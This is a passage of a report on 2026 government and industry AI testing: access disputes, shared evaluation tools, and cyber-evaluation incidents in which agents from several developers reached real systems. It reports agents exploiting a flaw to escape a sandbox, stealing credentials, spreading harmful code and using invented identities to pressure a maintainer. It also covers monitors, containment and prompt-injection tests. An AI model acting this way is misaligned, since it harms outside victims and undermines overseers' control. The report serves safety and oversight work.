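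It is unclear whether the government has published the text since then. The framework is known to be voluntary and to concern the evaluation of new models, and the order behind it asks for access before release. Judging it as part of an early warning system would also require knowing how long before release the government gets a model, which tests the government runs, and what happens if a model does badly.

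### The American centre

CAISI lost two directors during this period. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 21 July in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, who directs the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over as acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

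In June, administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the executive order. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for model evaluations to give more weight to security. Hindustan Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that some of their colleagues objected that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power. David Sacks, a White House adviser, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the release of new models.

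The centre kept testing internally. In July, Transformer described it as sidelined rather than threatened, saying that it had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington but that nobody in the government or the companies was legally obliged to heed them. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but to have had little influence on the decision.

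By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still no permanent director. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the centre was still not publishing its research. It also reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that officials had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

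CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, has $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In July, the publication Transformer put British funding at almost six times the American figure, with more than three times the staff. By either estimate, the United States spends far less on government testing than Britain, even though most frontier developers are based in the United States and Britain has no major developer.

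The halt in publication does not by itself prevent a warning, because a secret result can still reach an official who is able to act. But hospitals, banks, foreign governments and rival developers can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of, and outside experts can't check whether the test was any good. In July, after the order to stop, UK AISI did publish one finding, a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model.

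### The dispute over British access

The weakness of voluntary access became visible in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, UK AISI confirmed this, adding that it spoke daily with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and had long-standing arrangements to test their models.

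On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them (cited in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official told Politico that the developers were American and that the government followed this policy with every new frontier model. Neither company had replied to Kelly's request for confirmation when Kelly's article appeared.

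Since the models were already on sale, British testers could presumably use them as any customer could. Charnock and colleagues explain that this is a poor substitute because the safeguards on a commercial model can hide how capable it is, and usage limits may keep testers from running enough attempts for a reliable result. Most importantly, the public already has access to any dangerous capability found at this stage.

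British ministers spent the following weeks negotiating with the US government and the developers. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express, he did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. The press generally treated his statement as the end of the dispute. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that testing had resumed after the Trump administration blocked it, although ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

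The institute's later results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that access continued into December. Narayan did not promise that it would last. He said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### One tester or several

American officials gave no public security argument for reviewing models first, beyond the nationality of the companies. One argument they could have made is that every additional tester is another way for secrets or the model itself to get out. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on the security of outside evaluation. Louise Marie Hurel, one of the researchers, says the risks, from leaked intellectual property to exploitation by state-sponsored hackers, "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised" (Compare the Cloud, *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with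 security gaps*).

There is some evidence that the danger is real. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through an Anthropic contractor's access. The contractor doesn't appear to have been a safety tester, but an attacker could use a tester's account in the same way. Testers can also cause harm by accident. During one of UK AISI's cyber evaluations, agents acted against real people outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests in response and resumed most of its testing only at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For much of the month when the access dispute began, it could not have run those tests on the new models anyway.

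Both governments can also argue from sovereignty. The US can say that a state should be the first to learn what its own companies have built, particularly if the product is useful as a weapon. Britain can cite Narayan's argument, quoted in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that a state without meaningful control over the technologies it depends on cannot give its people any control over them either. Another government's assurance that a model is safe doesn't give Britain that control, especially when that government publishes no results.

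Having several testers is useful mostly because they have different blind spots, so a second team adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Transformer's reporting hints that the American and British teams differ. The safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI, the American centre, found. This isn't a fair comparison, since companies choose what to print and CAISI may have reported its findings privately. Government testers can also draw on secret intelligence about threats, as AISI argued in 2024, and two governments hold different intelligence.

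Having several testers also protects the warning system when one of them changes. CAISI lost two directors and its ability to speak publicly within four months, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its tests. UK AISI lost access to at least one model because of a decision made abroad. If either had been the only outside tester, the warning system would have failed.

On balance, security concerns justify strict conditions for testers more than they justify excluding a foreign institute. An institute that works through the developer's servers, with expiring accounts and full logs, never holds the model's parameters. It could still learn something about the model's offensive abilities that the developer's home government would prefer to keep to itself, and whether that matters between close allies is a political question.

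An American review that comes first is less harmful than an exclusive one, but it adds delay. If each institute needs 20 business days, two reviews take eight weeks in sequence or four in parallel. AISI estimated that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, so the extra four weeks are about a fifth of a doubling. A company that won't delay its release by those four weeks will in practice leave out the second tester.

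### Release is a late checkpoint

All these arrangements cover access before public release, but by then the developer's own staff have often already been using the model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies first use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

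*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists misuse by insiders, theft, and harmful actions by autonomous systems as risks that arise before the public has access to a model. Insider misuse and harmful autonomous actions can begin on the day employees start to work with the model.

The figures for Mythos Preview show how late outside testing would start if it had to end when the company announces the model. A tester with one week would start at least five weeks after the company's staff, and a tester with the 20 business days in the European code would start at least two weeks after them. To finish before internal use starts, the tester with 20 business days would need the model at least ten weeks before the announcement, and possibly much earlier.

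Testers wouldn't need the finished model for this. AL1 already includes snapshots from training, so a company could let outsiders test one snapshot before it gives its engineers the next. Results from a snapshot can understate the final model's capabilities, for the same reason that results from a long test can. The company would also have to build the testing into its training schedule, which is more demanding than giving testers a week's access before a launch.

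AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, posted on 12 October 2026, argues that progress in recent months has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It is not seeking to mandate requirements, so testing during development would be as voluntary as testing before release, unless the law requires it.

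#### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within a company, could close much of this gap because they could in principle examine a model before staff begin to use it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

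The Associated Press reported in November that Amodei and Altman were promoting independent firms to help vet their companies' safety practices, but it named no evaluator in place at either company, and it isn't clear that any have started work. The AP also noted that the companies can limit such evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked in the same report what role would remain for government testing if the largest companies set up their own evaluations.

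One advantage of a government institute is that it does not lose its funding when a developer dislikes its findings. An embedded evaluator may see more of the model sooner, but a company that can end the contract after an unwelcome result still controls the warnings. The pledges will be easier to judge once the contracts specify who can dismiss the evaluators and whether they may warn outsiders without the company's consent.

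## Shared testing environments and their containment

Testers with access to a model still need a safe environment to run it in. Building one can take months of engineering, so institutes, companies and contractors share much of what they build. In 2026, several of these environments failed to contain their agents, which attacked people and organisations that had no part in any test.

### Five things that testers share

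Test software is the easiest thing to share. It gives a model its tasks, carries out the model's commands and records the outcome. Two teams that use the same program can compare scores without wondering whether they counted attempts differently. AISI released its program, Inspect, in May 2024. Apollo Research tried it for three months and then retired its in-house framework, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR built its testing platform on top of Inspect, and some other government institutions also use Inspect. But if Inspect miscounted something, all of these testers could report the same wrong number, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Inspect's code is open, which reduces this risk because any of its more than 240 contributors might spot the fault.

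Shared task sets let testers in different places run the same tests on models. Inspect Evals, a companion to Inspect, offers more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and other abilities. But publicly downloadable tasks can end up in a model's training data.

Sharing computing infrastructure (the servers, sandboxes and simulated networks on which agents act) spreads a large cost over many tests, but it can also bring secrets within an agent's reach. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which an agent identified the institute and one of its operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. On a shared platform, an agent working for one organisation might learn about the others.

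Sharing the model itself, as companies do when they let an institute test it before release, lets a second tester try to replicate a result and check whether it depended on the first tester's tools. The obvious risks are theft and misuse. A less obvious risk is that every tester who receives the model is also exposed to its undesirable behavior.

Finally, testers can share their results. A full transcript lets outsiders check how testers interpreted a run, which a score alone doesn't. But transcripts can contain working attacks and details about the victims. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the rest for the time being to protect the organisations its models had broken into.

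### One test in AISI's open-source stack

A researcher might test whether a model can break into a simulated company network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's Engineering Playbook, published on 18 June 2026, divides the infrastructure needed for such a test into five layers called Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale.

The researcher works on a platform that supplies a machine, data and computing power (Run). She writes the test there in Inspect (Evaluate), specifying the model's instructions, its tools and the criteria for success. Inspect sends requests to the model through a service that keeps an audit record and controls costs (Connect). A closed model runs on its developer's servers, but the institute has to host a large open-weight model itself, which can take a supercomputer (Scale).

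The model replies with text, such as a command that lists the machines on the network. Inspect runs the command inside a sandbox (Isolate) because nobody has checked it, then sends the output back to the model, which chooses its next command. This repeats until the model retrieves the data or uses up its budget. In August 2025, AISI released a separate toolkit for sandboxing because the instructions come directly from the agent under test. The Playbook advises testers to match the containment to the risk of the work.

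A sandbox confines the effects of the model's commands, but the model itself may be running in another country. Testers have two boundaries to guard, one separating the commands from their own systems and the other separating the commands from the internet. A tester can close the first and leave the second open, as AISI deliberately did in its cyber tests.

When the run ends, Inspect scores it and stores a log of the steps. The score shows only whether the model succeeded, so testers need the log to see how it did so and whether it cheated or the task was broken. Some runs last more than a day, and nobody can read hundreds of such logs closely. AISI therefore offers Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing transcripts, and Transect, which helps a tester follow an agent's work, choose what to study closely and check an interpretation against the transcript.

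### Why secret tasks and open methods conflict

AISI publishes its software and describes its methods, but keeps some of its tasks private, including the biology and chemistry questions described earlier. One reason is that leaked tasks inflate scores. Suppose a model can solve 30% of a set of 100 tasks on its own, but saw the answers to 20 of them in training. It will get those 20 right and 30% of the other 80, for a score of 44%. The inflated score might set off a false alarm, and testers who know about the leak may wrongly blame it for a high score that reflects a real danger.

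Some tasks are also dangerous to publish, because a good test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge. Government testers can't publish tasks that draw on classified intelligence.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the test or looking for its faults, and even expensive tests have faults. AISI built Zero Energy with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. Even so, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the setup error that gave the models too much initial access was in the range's own router. AISI found and disclosed the error, which readers couldn't have detected from the scores alone.

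Testers can compromise by publishing one set of tasks and keeping another of equal difficulty private. A model that does much better on the public set has probably been exposed to those tasks. But this check requires large sets. With 100 tasks in each, the 14-point gap in the example above would be statistically significant only about half the time.

Another compromise is to run the model where the tasks are kept. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched a testbed that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This works best for open-weight models, which testers can run on their own machines. When a closed model runs on its developer's servers, testers send the tasks to the developer in every run, and secrecy depends on the developer's promise not to keep the tasks or train on them.

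Keeping the tasks secret also makes a warning easier to dispute, because a company told that its model has crossed a threshold on tasks it has never seen has good reason to ask for proof. An independent reviewer could inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and settle whether they are sound without making them public. If the software, scoring rules and method of analysis are published, the reviewer has less to check.

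### How agents reached real systems in 2026

Within three weeks in the summer of 2026, disclosures showed that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had gone beyond what their cyber tests allowed. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against treating these cases as one repeated failure, because the controls failed in different ways.

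OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated environment to a system with internet access, and then broke into Hugging Face. According to ComplexDiscovery, Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion and began to contain it before OpenAI disclosed it.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents, which it made public on 30 July. In each, a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems during a test built by Irregular, the firm that also tested Astra for OpenAI. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

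In the most serious case, the models took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful code that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, and reading 10,000 would have raised the chance only to 36%. Checking beforehand whether a test machine can reach the internet takes far less work than reading that many transcripts.

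Anthropic's full search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, because the AI agents it relied on to decide what to look at had left them out. In August, while assembling material for an outside investigation by METR, the company found in those transcripts a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe. The faulty tests had therefore been letting models reach the internet for about half a year before anyone noticed.

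Other companies had the same problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited a basic flaw in a real website during a test with Irregular. The model's prompt had also ruled out internet access, and OpenAI said the model mistook the site for part of the simulation (Mint, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, 2026). A Meta model also compromised an outside organisation, and Irregular called this the "exact same" problem with the environment, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'*. The Record noted that Irregular's published findings did not give the total number of incidents.

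Google's case is less clear. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Irregular lists Google as a customer, but that doesn't show that the breach happened in Irregular's environment.

#### The 122 runs at AISI

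The incident at the British institute, AISI, happened while it was comparing an old cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. AISI reported that agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how the models would compare elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. Most of the actions came from a single line of activity.

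In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The agents had not escaped, because AISI had given them its usual internet access to download tools. It had not "explicitly told" them what they were prohibited from doing online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made it appear to the agent that the challenge had no legitimate solution. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior, because agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had what they needed.

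AISI had been preparing for unintended failures of containment. In March it published a benchmark of whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, and in early July it described using frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. Neither exercise would obviously have flagged a connection that the institute had opened deliberately. Containment decisions, like alarm thresholds, go out of date. The institute explained that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

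AISI's security team noticed the unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, through general monitoring of the institute's systems. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. No system was monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

### Is a shared supplier to blame?

One misconfiguration explains the cases at Irregular, which affected three competing companies. It doesn't explain the rest.

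| Incident | How the agents reached outside systems | Irregular's misconfiguration? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Broke out through an unknown flaw | No |
| OpenAI and a real website | Internet left open by mistake | Yes |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Internet left open by mistake | Yes |
| Meta | Internet left open by mistake | Yes |
| AISI | Internet opened on purpose | No |
| Moonshot AI | List of permitted connections too broad | No |

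Sharing a supplier makes it less likely that at least one company has a faulty test environment, but more likely that all of them do. Suppose three companies each need an environment, and any environment has a 10% chance of a serious misconfiguration. With three independent suppliers, there is a 27% chance that at least one company has the fault and a 0.1% chance that all three do. With one shared supplier, there is a 10% chance that all three have it and a 90% chance that none does. The expected number of faulty environments is 0.3 either way. A shared supplier can also fix the fault for everyone at once.

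For an early warning system, however, simultaneous failures are worse than scattered ones. Testers who discover a leak have to stop testing, and if they all stop at once, nobody is watching for new capabilities. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and a few days later AISI paused its riskiest ones for about two months. If the time horizon of frontier models doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it grows by about a third in two months.

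Sharing a supplier also seems to have made it less clear who was responsible for checking. Anthropic listed several precautions that it and Irregular could each have taken, including testing every path to the internet before the evaluations began and monitoring the logs in real time. Neither company did enough of this. Irregular attributed its part in the incidents to "human oversight", according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

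Testers shared habits even when they had no supplier in common. AISI described open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in frontier evaluations. Neither AISI's instructions nor the prompts in Anthropic's incidents clearly stated where the agents must stop. These habits made sense when models were too weak to do much outside a test. Separate suppliers would probably have copied them.

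Another common element was Mythos 5, which acted against outsiders at both Irregular and AISI. Anthropic first described the model's incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the model had kept writing that it was in a simulation. The company later concluded that it had trusted those statements too much. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

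The researchers also showed single outputs from the incident, without the rest of the run, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that a real system had produced the outputs. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies carrying on. The model treated the real world as a test, which is the reverse of evaluation awareness.

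In a simulated version of the hacking challenge, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic isn't sure how well these figures reflect behavior in real situations, but they suggest that testers need stronger containment for a reckless model than for a cautious one. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how reckless Mythos 5 was.

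### The repairs

AISI announced three changes after its incident. It would apply detailed network access controls to its cyber ranges, as it already did in all its other evaluations, and staff would have to justify any internet access instead of granting it by default. New monitoring would flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. Test designers would assume that a capable model may go beyond its assigned task, and would check that the intended solution works. The institute's security update of 1 October covered changes already made and work still to do, so it had resumed most of its testing before the repairs were complete.

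Irregular promised better documentation, log monitoring that can handle the traffic volume, and faster information sharing. Anthropic set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

Live monitoring is probably the most important of these changes, because the runs are long. Anthropic's incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a reviewer who reads the log afterwards is too late to prevent the damage. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in a statement on the incidents that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough".

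When Anthropic tested its monitors against the incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the run as having no real stakes. A monitor that checks an agent's network activity would not have this weakness.

#### The American key practices

On 16 October 2026 NIST published ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation, together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST's testing centre, CAISSI, helped to write them. The document refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order requires federal agencies to use that term. National Law Review (2026) sets out the practices in five stages:

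| Stage | Practices | Main advice to operators |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Give agents the least access they need, and assess the risk before each start |
| Detect | 3–4 | Monitor the model, its software, the machine and the network, and attack the monitors to test them |
| Respond | 5–6 | Shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence |
| Recover | 7 | Confirm that containment works before restarting |
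| Report | 8–10 | Tell those affected, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

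Anthropic's prompts told the models to attack and set no limits on where to look, so the models broke no explicit rule when they attacked real companies. The word "implicit" in the definition makes it hard for an operator to classify such a case as an agent merely following orders.

The definition of a near-miss could be even more useful for early warning. Arguably, every run in an environment with an accidental internet connection is a near-miss, even if the agent never uses the connection. Irregular's tests ran thousands of times, mostly as intended. Recording one of those uneventful runs as a near-miss might have revealed the fault before any model exploited it. The agencies ask operators to report near-misses voluntarily to CAISSI and to a centre at the NSA, which could warn other testers about the same fault.

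The definition excludes agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker, because they count as instructed. It isn't clear whether it covers the AISI agents that used what an earlier agent had left for them. The Mitiga co-founder objects to excluding agents instructed by attackers, and also complains that the document addresses organisations that train or evaluate agents but not the agents' victims. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October reached an outside party.

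The practices would have helped more in some of the 2026 cases than in others. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should restrict network access to a strict list of permitted connections and route it through a monitored gateway. That would have stopped the attacks through Irregular's open connections and, with a sensible list, those at AISI. Moonshot AI had a list, but it was too permissive. OpenAI's agents got out through an unknown flaw, and no list prevents that. For such cases, the agencies recommend decoys called canaries, which reveal that an agent has crossed its boundary. They also advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

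The agencies also want people to verify the key facts in investigations, with cross-checks by models from a different family. This advice is meant to supplement arrangements like Anthropic's large search, which relied on Claude to review the behaviour of Claude models. METR's investigation provides an independent check. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with METR.

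Before restarting, operators should also verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions. All of these practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, so contracts and lawsuits may give them some force. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its general guidance on incident response, and that participants in a NIST workshop worried that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can react.

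### Realistic or sealed?

Irregular opposes disconnecting every test from the internet, though that would be the simplest way to prevent such incidents. It argues that controlled access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model could do for them.

If sealing a range halves a model's measured time horizon, the alarm comes one doubling late, which is 4.7 months at AISI's estimated rate. Testers could compensate by halving the alarm threshold, but only if they know how much sealing lowers the measurement. They could estimate this by running older, weaker models both in the sealed range and online, where those models can do less damage, although the effect may be different for stronger models.

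Testers can also get much of the benefit of internet access without giving agents full access. AISI's agents needed to download tools, and tools stored in the sandbox would have met most of that need without letting the agents contact anyone. Tests that require up-to-date information are harder to isolate from the internet. Question sets and written planning tasks, which make up much of biological testing, lose little or nothing offline unless looking things up is part of the test.

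Simulated networks can also be too easy. In Zero Energy, AISI had to turn off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well when one virtual machine ran inside another. The range also lacked a security team, real users and the kind of cloud identity service most organisations depend on. A model's success there may therefore overstate what it could do to a well-defended company.

Realism also contributed to the incidents at Irregular. The more closely an invented company resembles a real one, the harder it is for a model to tell when it has reached a real one. In one test, the invented company had the same name as a real website's domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm had believed the name belonged to nobody. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and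 the test network allowed access to it.

Telling the model exactly which systems are in scope would help, and it wouldn't make the simulated network less realistic. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone online at all if the prompts had specified this. But a model can still ignore the instruction. Anthropic later built a test whose only solution lies outside the stated scope, and its newer models still sometimes cross such boundaries.

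A monitored gateway is the better compromise for tests that need a connection. It can let an agent fetch what the task requires, block everything else and record each blocked attempt. Those records would also be evidence about the model's propensity to exceed its instructions, and collecting them wouldn't depend on someone outside catching the behaviour. The evidence would be imperfect, because an agent that is repeatedly blocked may work out that it is in a test.

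## Joint tests by government institutes

In a joint test, institutes from several countries examine the same model and compare their results. A warning from several governments is harder to dismiss than one from a single government, and differences between the results can reveal a mistake in one of the tests.

The largest group that runs such tests is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has published three exercises, all of which focused more on how to test models than on what the models could do. The United Kingdom and the United States have also evaluated particular models together, which is closer to early warning.

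### From common tasks to an agreed score

The institutes first choose the models and a common set of tasks, usually from public benchmarks, and then divide the work. One or more institutes lead the exercise, run the models and write the grading instructions. The others contribute tasks, translate them, grade answers in their own languages or repeat part of the test on their own machines.

Next, the institutes fix the test settings, such as the prompt, the number of attempts, the token limit and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. If two institutes use the same settings and still get different scores, they can look for the cause in their software or computing environment.

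Translation causes problems of its own. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which machines translated some of the prompts and native speakers checked them. The Canadian institute had to correct its Cantonese prompts heavily because the machine translation kept mixing in Mandarin. A copyright prompt involving T. S. Eliot's poems could not test misuse in Canada, where the poems have been out of copyright since 2016. In tests of agents, which can call programs known as tools, the institutes also have to decide which parts of the tools' code to translate.

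A second language model, the judge, then grades each answer, and native speakers check its verdicts. In the language exercise, the human's verdict counted if the human and the judge disagreed. When institutes get different scores, they can exchange code and logs and read the transcripts together to find out why.

### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, in October and November 2024. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American institute also ran MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The institutes knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy for them to learn anything new about the model, but they wanted to practise working together.

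On GSM8K, Singapore's team first measured the model's score at 89.9%, the British team at 94.8% and the American team at 96.4%. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* attributes the gap to differences in token limits and in output parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. After the teams debugged the code together, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The share of answers marked wrong fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about six in ten of the model's apparent errors came from the test setup.

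The scores on SQuAD2.0 differed because the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. They measured performance by F1, a score out of 100 that falls if an answer leaves out correct material or adds incorrect material.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed, tuned to the test | 82.7 |
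| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |

If this test had measured a dangerous capability with an alarm threshold of 80, only the American institute would have raised the alarm. None of the three institutes made a mistake. The Americans had put more work into elicitation, so their score is the best guide to what the model could do, while the British score is closer to what a careless user would get. The institutes responded by reporting the range of scores across prompting strategies, and they discussed registering their methods before testing so that nobody could choose a method after seeing the results.

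On MMMLU, the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were always in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise, published in February 2025, examined whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. Singapore's institute led it and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing environment changed the results.

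The institutes translated most of the test set's 699 English prompts into nine languages, which produced more than 6,000 new ones. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model was which.

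The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half the jailbreak prompts. But on privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, by up to 14 points.

The automated judge was a bigger problem than the translations. Its ratings differed from those of the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These rates are as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was trying to measure. Some of the errors may cancel out, but a common one made models look safer than they were. Models often began with a warning and then gave the harmful information, and the judge rated the answer acceptable because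 of the warning. For example, one user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of another man's hair. The model explained how to preserve the sample and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge rated this answer acceptable, but the human grader did not.

Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative. The reported results come from a single run per language, and most languages had only a few graders, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

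### Agents that leak, defraud and hack

The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved from testing conversation to testing agents. The United States did not take part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe the tasks on fraud and leaks. Some users asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. Other requests were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A third kind of request was harmless but carried a hidden risk, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so no money or data could reach a real person.

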